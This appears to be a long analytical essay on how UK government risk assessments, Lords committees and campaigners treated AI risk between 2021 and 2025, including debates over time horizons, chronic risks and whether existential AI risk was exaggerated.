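The committee spent the morning of 13 January 2021 on risks from technology. The witnesses were Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Stephen Cave of another Cambridge research centre, Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce and John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*. Lord O'Shaughnessy asked them which technological risks the national assessment did not properly account for (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

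Beard mostly criticised the assessment itself, and traced its problems to the word "security" in its name. Officials had built the method around security threats, and Beard thought that this had four consequences:

- They considered only the immediate future, although some technological risks need action years before they reach their full extent.
- They treated risks as events that arrive from outside. Beard called these "just bad things that might happen", and did not consider them risks in the proper sense.
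- They split risks into many separate items, with a lot of attention to attacks, a reasonable amount to accidents and very little to failures of whole systems.
- They classified the document, so it did not get the scrutiny or peer review that Beard would expect for academic work.

The second criticism is the least obvious, but it matters for AI because a government helps to create the risks from AI by deciding where to use it, whereas it has no control over whether a storm arrives. Lord Clement-Jones made a similar point during the session when he raised the government's own use of technology as a possible source of risk.

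The two-year problem also appears in Beard's example from the Ministry of Defence. The ministry assessed the risks of new technologies before buying them, which Beard welcomed, but only under present conditions. It did not consider how equipment would interact with other technologies 10, 20 or 30 years later, when the armed forces might still be using it.

Some of Beard's other evidence slightly supports Hargreaves's defence. Lord Willetts asked about horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of new risks and opportunities. Beard replied that trained forecasters can make very good predictions about 12 months ahead, but that there was no real evidence that anybody had an advantage beyond that. If that is right, neither an official's nor an academic's estimate of the chance of an AI disaster by 2040 would deserve much trust.

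Beard saw horizon scanning as a way of pooling what very different people know and agreeing on priorities. It works best when outsiders can see how the group reached its conclusions and who was left out. On this view, looking further ahead could give officials a list of developments to watch and some idea of what to do if they happen, without having to score them for the matrix. That would avoid much of Hargreaves's objection but leave AI outside the scoring system that decides most of the planning.

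None of the witnesses asked for AI to have its own entry. Cave compared AI to the steam engine and thought it was a mistake to look for discrete technological risks to chart alongside flooding. At the end, Lord Mair asked each witness for a single recommendation. Gorski wanted more people involved in discussions of AI ethics and risk, Cave wanted officials to separate causes from outcomes, and Thornhill wanted emergency exercises to include ordinary citizens. Beard wanted safety to become as natural a part of AI engineering as it is of bridge-building.

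The witnesses spent much more time on cyberattacks, disinformation, unreliable algorithms and public understanding than on catastrophe. Lord Rees asked whether AI would help hackers more than defenders. Nobody described how people might lose control of an AI system. Thornhill came closest by mentioning that experts disagreed about existential risk from AI, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at opposite ends of the range. The most advanced system anybody discussed was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of 2020, which Thornhill had tried and found impressive, mainly as a possible source of disinformation. The session gave peers good reasons to reform the NSRA, but little to put in a scenario about AI.

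### What the committee recommended

The committee published its report on 3 December 2021. It wanted the Cabinet Office to keep producing the NSRA, but to turn it into a "National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment" that linked each risk to plans for preventing and responding to it. The main changes to the method were:

- **A longer horizon.** Officials would look five years ahead and reassess every risk each year, or more often if it was changing fast. Chronic, unlikely, unpredictable and especially serious risks would also get a 15-year assessment.
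- **A second matrix.** This would plot impact against vulnerability, alongside the existing one for impact and likelihood.
- **More scenarios.** Risks that could take several forms would have several scenarios, and some scenarios would follow a disaster as it spread from one system to another.
- **Consequences first.** Most planning would start from effects that many emergencies share, with a shorter list of very severe risks and risks that need specialised plans.
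- **A presumption of publication.** The government would publish the Official-Sensitive version except where this would directly threaten national security.

The 15-year assessment would raise AI's score much more than the new five-year horizon would. In the worked example above, the growing risk scores 1 over two years, 2 over five years and 4 over 15 years. The committee did not explain how officials should make estimates that far ahead, or whether a long-term assessment needed a number.

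The committee also recommended sorting risks by how they need to be managed, using six categories devised by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. One, "Pandora's box", is for risks where both the likelihood and the impact are uncertain and the damage would be widespread, lasting and irreversible. The committee's example was the use of organic pollutants. A permanent loss of control over AI would also fit the description well. Officials who put it in this category would have reason to concentrate on prevention, since a response plan is of limited use against irreversible damage.

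To check that departments acted, the committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would be separate from the ministries and would set standards, commission research and audit departments' plans. This resembles the scheme in *Future Proof*, except that it merges the risk officer and the independent auditor into one body. That is simpler, but the risk officer would be auditing plans against standards written by the same office. The committee did not propose a unit for AI.

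Members rejected relying on a new minister for resilience. Letwin had told them that such a minister would never be senior enough to make the Chancellor pay for something that was not yet happening. The same objection could apply to a Chief Risk Officer, who would control even less money, but an officer required to publish audits could at least embarrass a department that had done nothing.

None of the report's 59 numbered conclusions and recommendations mentions AI. The account of the inquiry lists AI among the subjects on which the committee heard evidence, but AI did not get a boxed section, unlike climate change, space weather, biological security, Covid-19, a volcanic eruption and the Derbyshire reservoir. Lord Clement-Jones, who had hoped for more, recalled in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that he had joined the committee expecting it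 to grapple with extreme and existential risks, particularly those from technologies such as AI.

The committee did not explain the omission, but it was probably due largely to members' decision that the best response to unpredictable risks was to make the country more resilient overall. Singling out AI would not have fitted well with that approach. Campaigners could still use the report, because AI was an obvious candidate for the 15-year assessment and the shorter list of very severe risks, but they would have to make that argument themselves.

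The committee ceased to exist when it published its report, according to the House of Lords. Its members had asked for a permanent joint committee of both Houses to take over the work, with full access to the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and for each House to debate the assessment every year.

### How independent was the inquiry?

Three of the twelve members had ties to the Cambridge centre. Lord Rees had co-founded it, and Lord Browne of Ladyton and Lord Triesman were visiting researchers there. All three declared these ties in the committee's report, and Browne also mentioned his at the session where Beard gave evidence. Rees had proposed the inquiry and, partway through it, endorsed *Future Proof*.

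According to its website, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also supplied written papers on extreme risks and on horizon scanning, and Beard and the centre's executive director, Catherine Rhodes, gave oral evidence. Two more witnesses came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

Campaigners had also helped to bring about the inquiry. Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who wrote the 2020 paper on the NSRA's faults, ran the office of the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. APPGs bring together MPs and peers with a shared interest but have no formal powers. Cambridge students had set this one up in 2017 with the centre's support, and charitable grants paid for its staff. Brian and Hilton (2021) wrote in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* that the group's work in the previous year had led to the new select committee.

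Hilton later claimed 50% of the combined credit for the creation of the committee and a government promise to review its method of risk assessment, posting online as weeatquince (2025) in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. Hilton also estimated a 67% chance that they would not have happened without the group.

These estimates are a campaigner's assessment of their own success, and the post does not show how Hilton arrived at them. The post also says the committee was confirmed in April 2020, although the Liaison Committee was still hearing rival proposals in July. But the general claim is plausible, since Hilton worked for Rees on the campaign for a committee and Rees then persuaded the Lords to appoint one.

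The campaigners therefore had a good deal of influence over whether the inquiry took place, and some over what it asked. In its call for evidence, the inquiry asked which risks the NSRA's entry criteria excluded and how that affected long-term resilience. That question implies that the criteria exclude something important, as Hilton also argued.

They seem to have had less influence over the answers. In the part of the report on the NSRA's method, the committee cited dozens of witnesses and submissions, but only one witness from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, the biosecurity researcher Piers Millett. It did not cite Beard there, though it reached similar conclusions. The other nine members had declared no connection with the Cambridge centre, and the committee's specialist adviser was a professor of disaster risk at University College London. If the three members with ties wanted the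 report to promote concern about AI, they had very little success.

Government advisers and officials also conceded some of the main points under questioning. Vallance conceded the point about the two-year horizon, and Hargreaves the point about the lack of independent challenge.

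## What did the government change by 2025, and how much of it was due to the campaign?

Between September 2021 and July 2025, ministers lengthened the time horizon for some risks, published much more of the classified assessment, and produced a separate analysis of long-term risks with a chapter on AI. They did not give AI a scored entry in the NRR or create the independent body that the researchers and the Lords committee wanted. Campaigners had asked for several of these changes, but so had other people, and the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT also gave ministers reasons to act.

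### A sentence about non-aligned AI

The first apparent success came on 22 September 2021, sixteen weeks after CLTR published *Future Proof*. Ministers wrote in the UK government's *National AI Strategy* that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with "the unforeseeable changes that it would mean for the UK and the world". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. It is non-aligned if its goals conflict with people's goals.

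The same short passage covers nearer dangers, such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure, and contains some promises about the longer term. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, including by evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. The government would monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly, and work with defence, national security and leading researchers to learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

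*Future Proof* had asked for more technical experts, a programme to track AI progress, and subsidised computing power for safety research, so the overlap is considerable. But the researchers wanted the government to hire people and pay for computing, and they proposed annual budgets, while ministers promised only to evaluate the need. Ministers also left how emergency planning should deal with new technologies to a future resilience strategy.

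### The reply to the Lords

The Cabinet Office published its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 17 March 2022. The response does not mention AI, which is unsurprising because none of the committee's recommendations did.

In its reply to 30 recommendations, the government accepted nine, agreed with "the principle" of 18, rejected two and left one to a separate review. The two it rejected had little to do with extreme risks. One would have legally required infrastructure operators to publish audited continuity plans, and the other would have paid volunteers who miss work during an emergency. The more important refusals are among the 18, because agreeing with the principle allowed the Cabinet Office to endorse an aim without adopting the measure.

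The Cabinet Office accepted only part of the committee's request on time horizons. The committee had asked for every risk to be assessed over five years, and for some to be assessed over 15 years as well. The Cabinet Office agreed to measure risks over "up to 5 years" where appropriate, but kept two years for many malicious risks because it considered the uncertainty beyond that "unacceptably high". It reprinted the request for a 15-year assessment but did not answer it.

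This was a small improvement for AI risks. The government would still assess a terrorist's use of AI over no more than two years, though it could assess an AI accident over five. A five-year assessment also misses most of a danger that grows over two decades, as the earlier worked example showed.

The Cabinet Office gave firmer answers on some other parts of the method. It agreed to use several scenarios for a risk when those scenarios would need different responses, and to update risks continuously instead of waiting for the next edition. But it agreed only to "consider the value" of a greater focus on vulnerability.

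The government also decided to assess chronic risks separately from acute ones, with their own method, but still "within the NSRA". This decision attracted little attention at the time, but it probably affected the treatment of AI more than anything else in the reply.

The Cabinet Office promised to consider the proposed Chief Risk Officer and Office for Preparedness and Resilience further after the Covid-19 Inquiry and an internal review of crisis management. It worried that a new body might weaken the accountability of the people already responsible for each risk. Ord and colleagues, by contrast, had started from the belief that nobody was accountable for risk as a whole.

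### The Resilience Framework and the debate

The government published its resilience strategy in December 2022 under a more modest name, the Resilience Framework. Penny Mordaunt, the minister who launched the work in July 2021, had written of a need to understand "the prospects of humanity against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters". CLTR's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* quotes this to show how much less ambitious the plans had become.

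The UK government's framework lists "rapid technological change" among the challenges facing the country, but its chapter on risk does not mention AI as a danger. Its examples of chronic risks are an enduring health emergency and organised crime. The chapter repeats the promise to measure some risks over five years and to separate chronic risks from acute ones.

The government did not appoint a Chief Risk Officer. It created a Head of Resilience, who would guide good practice, encourage departments to meet standards and test their planning. Under the framework, this person must not duplicate or cut across the responsibilities of departments or existing senior officials, whereas a bank's chief risk officer has to cut across other people's responsibilities to some extent to be effective.

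CLTR called the framework "a welcome first step" and praised its longer horizon, but wanted one of 15 to 25 years for chronic risks that could be catastrophic or existential. It suggested that these risks might need their own register, and wanted extreme risks from AI, climate change and biology to feature more prominently. It thought the Head of Resilience could do the job of a Chief Risk Officer, but only with real oversight powers and a duty to report to an independent institute as well as to ministers.

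CLTR's only stated reason for the longer horizon was that five years would not capture all these risks. In the survey forecast in *Future Proof*, the median date for human-level AI was 2040. A 15-year assessment begun in December 2022 would have ended in 2037, before that date, but at the upper figure of 25 years it would have run to 2047.

Peers debated the committee's report on 12 January 2023. Lord Clement-Jones named AGI alongside climate change as a "generational" risk that the government did not adequately assess or plan for, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), which reproduces the official record. He asked why ministers would not commit to looking more than five years ahead.

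The minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, had not answered this when Clement-Jones interrupted to ask again. She replied that "the main focus is on the next five years" and offered to discuss it with him later. She added that extreme risks would not necessarily "arrive tomorrow" and that she sympathised with his point. Her reply was a fairly clear admission that the committee had not got its 15-year assessment.

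Neville-Rolfe mentioned AI as a risk only once, when she gave it and climate change as examples of chronic risks. She told peers that chronic risks needed a different type of response from acute risks such as flooding or terrorism. The government had therefore classed AI as a chronic risk before it published any assessment of whether some AI risks might be acute.

Neville-Rolfe said the government had not chosen to establish a new body, although it was trying to address "the spirit" of the recommendation, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Browne had suggested copying the Climate Change Committee, an independent body set up by law to advise the government and monitor its progress. She replied that existing committees were the best way to hold departments to account.

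### AI in the 2023 register

The 2023 NRR, published that August, was much more open than its predecessors. It included 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020, and covered a five-year period for non-malicious ones. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, wrote that it was the first edition based directly on the classified assessment. Dowden (2023), in *Foreword*, added that officials had left information out only for a specific reason, such as national security. This is close to the presumption of publication the Lords committee had asked for.

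Dowden also named AI among the technologies "transforming our world", with both opportunities and risks. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security*, the register refers to "a range of potential risks" from AI and uncertainty about its effects. It also cites the government's plan to host the first global summit on AI safety. Tech Monitor noted the register's two examples of harm, more misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness.

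None of this gave AI an entry in the register. AI had no scenario, score or place on the matrix because officials had removed all the chronic risks. Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, reported that the removed risks included AI, climate change, organised crime and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs.

The register acknowledged that AI's effects spanned "chronic and acute" risks, which makes the omission harder to defend. If some of the effects are acute, they belong in a list of acute risks, or the government needs to explain which existing entries cover them.

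CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) made roughly this complaint. It noted that AI was missing from the acute risks and gave accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of what AI could make worse. Neither *Future Proof* nor the researchers' 2022 joint paper had objected to AI's absence from the list.

CLTR's three examples were not ideal. None described a disaster that only AI could cause, and officials could reply that the register already included several cyberattacks.

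CLTR also warned that removing chronic risks from the NRR made it important to assess them thoroughly and soon. It repeated its request for a 15- to 25-year horizon and asked that the new assessment include extreme risks. It did welcome the "central risk function" that the government had proposed earlier that year to identify and monitor AI risks.

The UK government took almost two years to replace the assessment of chronic risks that it had removed from the register. In December 2023 it was still reporting "work on defining chronic risks". By January 2025 it had finished an analysis but kept it classified, so the public had no official replacement to read until July 2025.

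### The two documents of 2025

The January 2025 edition of the NRR changed little about AI. The UK government described AI as "another risk being examined", with effects on both chronic and acute risks, and gave the same two examples as in 2023. A table of chronic risks includes "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)". The edition's list of important changes since 2023 includes gas supplies, wildfires and African swine fever, but not AI.

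In 2022 the Cabinet Office promised to assess chronic risks separately within the NSRA, but according to the 2025 register, the NSRA no longer includes them. In its resilience action plan of July 2025, the UK government wrote that it plans for every risk in the NSRA through a lead department, so that commitment does not cover chronic risks.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published the same month, is the fullest official treatment of AI in this period. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science identified 26 chronic risks. For each, they gathered evidence, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped connections with other risks, but they gave no likelihood scores.

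The four pages on AI concentrate on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They cover:

- **Present harms**, including biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, child abuse imagery and threats to privacy.
- **Misuse**, such as more sophisticated cyberattacks. A diagram links AI to the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, because frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons".
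- **Effects on work**, including lost jobs and lower income tax revenue.
- **International competition**, where an arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse.

The AI chapter in the government's 2025 analysis of long-term risks does not mention AGI, although in 2021 the government had named non-aligned AGI as a long-term risk that it took seriously. The chapter does not describe a loss of control either. The closest it comes is a remark in the opening definition that rapid advances could outpace safety measures.

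Some of the evidence was also old for such a fast-moving subject. The chapter cites a 2023 review for its statement that the computing power used to train AI models is "currently" doubling every three to four months.

The analysis also lacks the fixed time horizon that CLTR wanted. It divides the future of AI into "short-term trajectories" and "longer-term uncertainties" without giving dates. A suggested workshop exercise looks 20 years ahead, but organisations are meant to run it themselves. The instructions warn against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", although they later encourage participants not to reject any idea as too improbable. A facilitator who followed the warning might cut short a discussion of human extinction.

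Leaving out probabilities answers one of Hilton's objections, that officials might exclude a new technology based on a guess, but it also makes the 26 risks hard to rank. The analysis identifies the most important ones by counting their connections, and gives most prominence to state threats, terrorism, cyber security, climate change and weakening international institutions. This method gives a link to higher unemployment the same weight as a link to a biological attack.

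### What the government refused or never built

By July 2025 the researchers and the Lords committee had not got most of the new institutions they wanted, or the changes to the method that would have mattered most for AI.

| Request | Official answer | Position in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government Chief Risk Officer | "Further consideration" in 2022 | Not created; a Head of Resilience has a weaker role |
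| Independent institute or office to audit plans | Minister told peers in 2023 that the government had not chosen to set up a new body | Not created |
| 15-year assessment (Lords) or 15 to 25 years (CLTR) | No answer in 2022; "main focus" on five years in 2023 | Two years for malicious risks, five for others, no fixed period for chronic risks |
| Matrix of impact against vulnerability | "Consider the value" of more focus on vulnerability | The published matrix still shows impact against likelihood |
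| AI Risk Unit in the business department | No specific reply in these documents | Not created in that form |

The last row needs qualification. The government did set up a body for AI risk, the AI Security Institute (AISI), with far more staff than the three Ord had proposed. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it tests advanced models and advises ministers. The science department also keeps an AI risk register, as Jarvis told Parliament in 2026. Neither audits other departments, as the proposed independent institute would have done.

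The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a much more powerful supporter with statutory powers and evidence from former prime ministers, later backed the demand for an independent body. It recommended one in its first report in July 2024, but a year later the government had not set one up. The campaigners' failure to get one is therefore weak evidence about the quality of their case, since even a public inquiry into a pandemic could not get one quickly.

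### Who can take credit for the new method?

There is good evidence that the Lords committee influenced the NSRA. Neville-Rolfe told peers that its recommendations had informed the changes, and the Cabinet Office wrote that it had worked closely with the committee during its own review of the method. Since campaigners helped bring about the inquiry, they can claim some indirect credit. Hilton claims half the combined credit for the committee and the government's promise of a review, which is more than these statements support.

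Both statements also credit the Royal Academy of Engineering. The Cabinet Office asked the academy in 2021 to examine the 2019 NSRA. Neville-Rolfe dated the academy's review to September 2021, three months before the Lords committee reported. The reviewers studied practice in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals and interviewed people who manage large risks, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*. They focused on how to design scenarios and trace links between risks.

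The academy's findings contributed to the Resilience Framework, as CIR Magazine's *Engineering techniques can help risk owners build organisational resilience* reported when the academy published them in April 2023. The University of Sheffield, where the professor who led the review worked, presented the 2023 register as a follow-up to that review. The dates and the minister's statement support the university's claim, although universities also tend to claim influence.

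The use of several scenarios shows how hard it is to divide the credit. The Lords committee recommended the change, the academy worked on scenario design, and the UK government presented the change in its 2025 register as a lesson from Covid-19. All three influences could have contributed, and officials might well have made the change even if one had been missing.

The Cabinet Office added a fourth explanation, writing that it had identified many of the improvements separately, through its own reviews and a National Audit Office report on preparedness for Covid-19. A department has an obvious interest in claiming that it thought of something before its critics did, and also in being polite to a committee of peers, so neither kind of statement alone can settle how much of the change was due to the campaign.

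According to Hilton, the NSRA had looked five years ahead until 2019, so the five-year horizon for non-malicious risks was a return to earlier practice rather than a new idea. Outside pressure may still have persuaded officials that the change to two years was a mistake.

*Future Proof* also did not cause the government to write a resilience strategy. In the UK government's *Resilience Strategy Call for Evidence*, ministers traced the work to the Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, which they had published in March 2021, more than two months before CLTR published *Future Proof*. Researchers were lobbying by then and may have influenced the Integrated Review in private, but no public document shows that they did.

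### The pandemic and the inquiry

Covid-19 was the largest influence on the general reform of risk assessment. It gave Lord Rees the argument for an inquiry, prompted the reviews that the Cabinet Office cited, and made the old method embarrassing to defend. Without the pandemic, the campaigners' case would have attracted much less interest.

The public inquiry into the pandemic is a separate cause, and arrived too late to explain the first changes. According to the UK Government (2023), officials had already updated the NSRA in 2022 using the new method. The inquiry published its recommendations on risk assessment two years later. It wanted the government to:

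- stop relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk;
- assess long-term risks alongside short-term ones, and how they interact;
- consider prevention as well as response;
- examine the effects on vulnerable people and the country's capacity to cope.

Several of these repeat the Lords committee's 2021 recommendations. The inquiry's published evidence includes the government's reply to the committee, so the committee's ideas may have reached ministers a second time through the inquiry.

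The inquiry can more plausibly be credited with the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, though only in part. Officials announced the separate treatment of chronic risks in March 2022, so the inquiry did not start the work. But the analysis was still classified in January 2025, and the government published it six months later, while carrying out the inquiry's recommendations. The government also included it in a list of publications that accompanied its progress report to the inquiry. The maps of connections between chronic and acute risks closely fit the inquiry's second recommendation. CLTR had also asked for an assessment of chronic risks, but the government did not mention CLTR when it explained why it had published one.

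### ChatGPT and the attention to AI

The pandemic does not explain why ministers began to write about AI. Official documents from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 differ sharply. The March 2022 reply does not mention AI, and the Resilience Framework, which officials must have largely finished before the release, does not discuss AI as a danger in its chapter on risk. By August 2023, the NRR mentioned AI in its foreword and advertised a global summit on AI safety.

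The researchers had been making much the same case about AI since 2021, so their arguments alone are unlikely to explain such a sudden change. The release of ChatGPT and the public alarm that followed are a better explanation. The campaigners may still have had real influence, since ministers who suddenly wanted advice on AI could turn to people who had been offering it for years. But it is a guess that this affected the wording of the register.

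The 2021 AI strategy is the strongest evidence that the campaign influenced the government. It came out 14 months before ChatGPT, when few politicians talked about AGI, and "non-aligned" was a term from the researchers' field. The strategy's promises to monitor progress and evaluate technical expertise also resemble the requests in *Future Proof*. Some of the campaign's supporters have credited *Future Proof* with the passage.

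The UK government instead credited the AI Council, an independent group of experts that advised ministers, writing that it had "played a key role" in the strategy and informed its direction. AI safety researchers probably influenced the sentence about AGI, either directly or through people who had read their work. It is much less certain that *Future Proof* in particular influenced it, because the evidence is similar wording and a gap of sixteen weeks.

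Officials first separated chronic risks and then took them out of the NSRA. This decision had the greatest effect on AI's place in the system, but it does not seem to have come from the campaign. The Lords committee wanted chronic risks to stay in the NSRA and also get a longer assessment. CLTR suggested a separate register for some of these risks in December 2022, but by then the Cabinet Office had been planning the separation for at least nine months.

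## Was catastrophic AI risk overstated, as a Lords committee argued in 2024?

In 2021 campaigners complained that ministers gave too little thought to an AI catastrophe, but by the end of 2023 some peers thought ministers were giving it too much. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". The committee also told the government to find out how a lesser catastrophe might happen, and asked it to publish an AI risk register, preferably one aligned with the NSRA. The request for a register went further than *Future Proof*, which had made no specific request about AI in the national assessment.

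### An inquiry about the next three years

The committee, led by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston, began work in July 2023. It chose large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as a manageable case study of AI that generates text and images. Members heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence, met small businesses and visited Google. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, advised them.

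The committee settled on a three-year period before hearing any witnesses. At the first hearing, according to the UK Parliament transcript, Stowell said that members wanted to look at "the here and now" rather than necessarily focusing on the future. That was a sensible way to produce advice that ministers could use quickly, but a poor way to judge existential risk, which even worried researchers such as Toby Ord had mostly discussed over decades. Two years earlier, another Lords committee had criticised the government for looking just two years ahead.

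### What the committee thought was likely

Members borrowed the NRR's impact scale to describe security risks from language models. They did not attempt a full assessment of the kind officials carry out for the NSRA, and they noted that AI might be both a chronic and an acute risk. They sorted the dangers into three groups:

| Risk | Examples | Scale | Committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | Cyberattacks, terrorist propaganda and instructions, child abuse imagery, disinformation | Minor to moderate, so at most 200 deaths | Needs attention now |
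| Catastrophic | Release of a biological or chemical agent, destructive cyber tools, failure of critical infrastructure | More than 1,000 deaths, or damage above £10 billion | "Not likely within three years", but possible |
| Existential | Loss of control over extremely capable AI | A global threat to human life | "Almost certain" not to happen within three years, "highly likely" not to within ten |

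Members expected that, in the near term, language models would mostly make existing crimes easier and cheaper rather than create new ones. Lyric Jain, who ran a company that counters disinformation, estimated that the Russian campaign to influence the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000.

The committee took catastrophic risks seriously. It cited evidence that language models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. An attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.

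The judgements about existential risk are harder to interpret because the committee gave no percentages. Its phrases match a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%. If members were using that scale, calling it "highly likely" that no existential disaster would happen within ten years left a 10–20% chance that one would. They probably did not mean that, since they also called the likelihood a "remote chance", which on the same scale means no more than about 5%. The committee could have meant one chance in 20 or one in a million, which would call for very different responses.

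The word "exaggerated" comes from the report's summary, and the section on existential risk is milder. In that section, the committee said that experts had no consensus about the long-term likelihood and that the government had a duty to monitor "all eventualities". It also hoped that concern would decline as people understood the technology better. Even if a disaster is very unlikely within ten years, people who worry about the next 50 are not necessarily exaggerating.

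### Whose evidence supported this?

One member asked Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, whether language models presented a limited risk or an existential one. According to the House of Lords transcript, Blunsom said that "limited" in this sense covered everything short of extinction, including risks that would be significant for the people affected. He did not see a strong existential risk from language models.

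Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was less reassuring. He agreed that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but called them "a piece of the puzzle". They could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, an ability he thought a system would need to overcome human resistance. He could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to solve this problem. His evidence supports the three-year forecast but gives little support to the claim that people were exaggerating.

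The committee also cited surveys in which some people in the industry gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, about a year after the end of the committee's ten-year period. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said that existing systems had "meaningfully different" capabilities from those an existential threat would require.

The committee cited answers from a hearing and five written submissions to support its view that catastrophes were less likely within three years. The submissions came from the Royal Academy of Engineering, the science department, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, the last three of which sold the technology. Citing these companies is awkward for a committee that suspected large AI companies of using talk of catastrophe to their own advantage. But companies can have reasons to stress the risk, which may lead to rules that only they can afford to follow,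 or to play it down, which may lead to no rules at all.

### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out nearer harms?

Part of the committee's case was about regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. If governments fear a catastrophe, they may demand tests or licences that only large companies can afford. Officials who lack technical knowledge may also rely on a few big companies to tell them which dangers matter.

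Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, warned against creating a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative claims about risk. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it had its own interest in lighter rules. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also worried about large companies' influence. The committee quoted its warning that these companies might distract policymakers "with far-off, improbable risks".

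Stowell used almost the same words in her own statement, which the law firm Burges Salmon reproduced. She did not want Britain to miss opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks". The committee did not adopt the phrase as a finding. It concluded that the danger of regulatory capture was "real and growing", and wanted officials to invite outside criticism of their policies and publish proposed standards for consultation.

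Members also argued that the government's focus on safety had displaced other work. During 2023 the government turned a taskforce set up to build British AI capability into the AI Safety Institute. The government also disbanded the AI Council, which it had credited with helping shape the 2021 AI strategy. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told members that the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks" while its work on skills and helping industries adopt AI was slipping.

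Some more immediate problems were certainly getting little attention. In November 2023 regulators still did not know how a promised central team would help them, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission had no specialists in AI governance. The science secretary, Donelan (2024), listed £10 million to prepare regulators for AI and £100 million for the AI Safety Institute. Copyright was probably the committee's best example of a neglected problem. Stowell (2024) contrasted the roughly £400 million allocated to the institute over several years with a failed series of roundtables between AI companies and the people whose work they used.

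But the government had also committed £1.5 billion to computing facilities in 2023, 15 times the institute's initial £100 million, so safety did not dominate the budget. Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that the work remained balanced even though the rhetoric had changed. The copyright talks broke down because the two sides could not agree, and they might have failed even under a government with no interest in catastrophic risk. The committee showed that some other work stalled while safety work grew, but it did not show that the growth in safety work caused the stall.

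The committee's categories also overlap. It counts ordinary cyberattacks as a near-term risk and destructive cyber tools as a catastrophic one, but testing how much a model helps hackers provides evidence about both. Near-term and catastrophic risks are more likely to compete for ministers' time or parliamentary time for a new law, and to compete when the near-term harm has little in common with a catastrophe, as with biased recruitment software.

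### Is a low three-year likelihood a reason to wait?

The government normally takes a potential disaster seriously even if it is unlikely to happen soon. For example, it has an operational plan for a national power cut, which it gave a 1–5% chance of happening over five years. The committee's phrase "not likely within three years" could describe a probability well below that or several times higher. The committee used the register's impact scale without its likelihood scale, so its conclusion cannot establish where a catastrophic AI risk would rank.

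Even a tiny existential risk can matter. The committee reported that terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales over the 18 years to March 2021, or about five a year. Around 60 million people live there, so a disaster with about a 1 in 12 million chance each year of killing them all would cause the same number of expected deaths per year.

Nobody can distinguish a chance of 1 in 12 million from zero, and the same arithmetic would justify spending money on almost any imaginable disaster, so we cannot use it to set a budget. It does show that calling a risk a "remote chance" is not enough reason to rank it last.

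A more practical test is how long the preparations would take. Arnav Joshi, of the law firm Clifford Chance, told the committee that the European Union had started work on its AI law in 2019 and the law would not take effect until around 2025. If a government needs six years to make such a law and starts only when a danger appears in its three-year forecast, the law would take effect three years after the danger arrives. Russell thought engineers also had to change how they build AI, because safeguards added afterwards did not work. That change could take even longer than passing a law.

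The committee's confidence about the next ten years also fits poorly with its other findings and the evidence it heard. Members considered unexpected leaps in AI's ability to solve real problems a "realistic possibility" and accepted that these were hard to forecast. McLean told them that there were no agreed warning indicators for an AI catastrophe, although scientists had good ones for pandemics.

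On the other hand, ministers can do more about a fraudster who clones someone's voice than about a machine that does not exist yet. Low likelihood is a fair reason not to spend heavily on emergency plans for such a machine. It is a worse reason not to study the problem, because research is relatively cheap and can take years. The committee accepted much of this, and asked the government to:

- **Identify the routes to catastrophe.** The AI Safety Institute would publish an assessment of how engineers' work might lead to one, with warning indicators, "as an immediate priority".
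- **Make safety tests compulsory.** The tests would apply to the riskiest models, and the government could suspend a release or order a recall. Members thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary agreements in the long run.
- **Track openly available models.** Once a developer has let people download a model, nobody can take it back.
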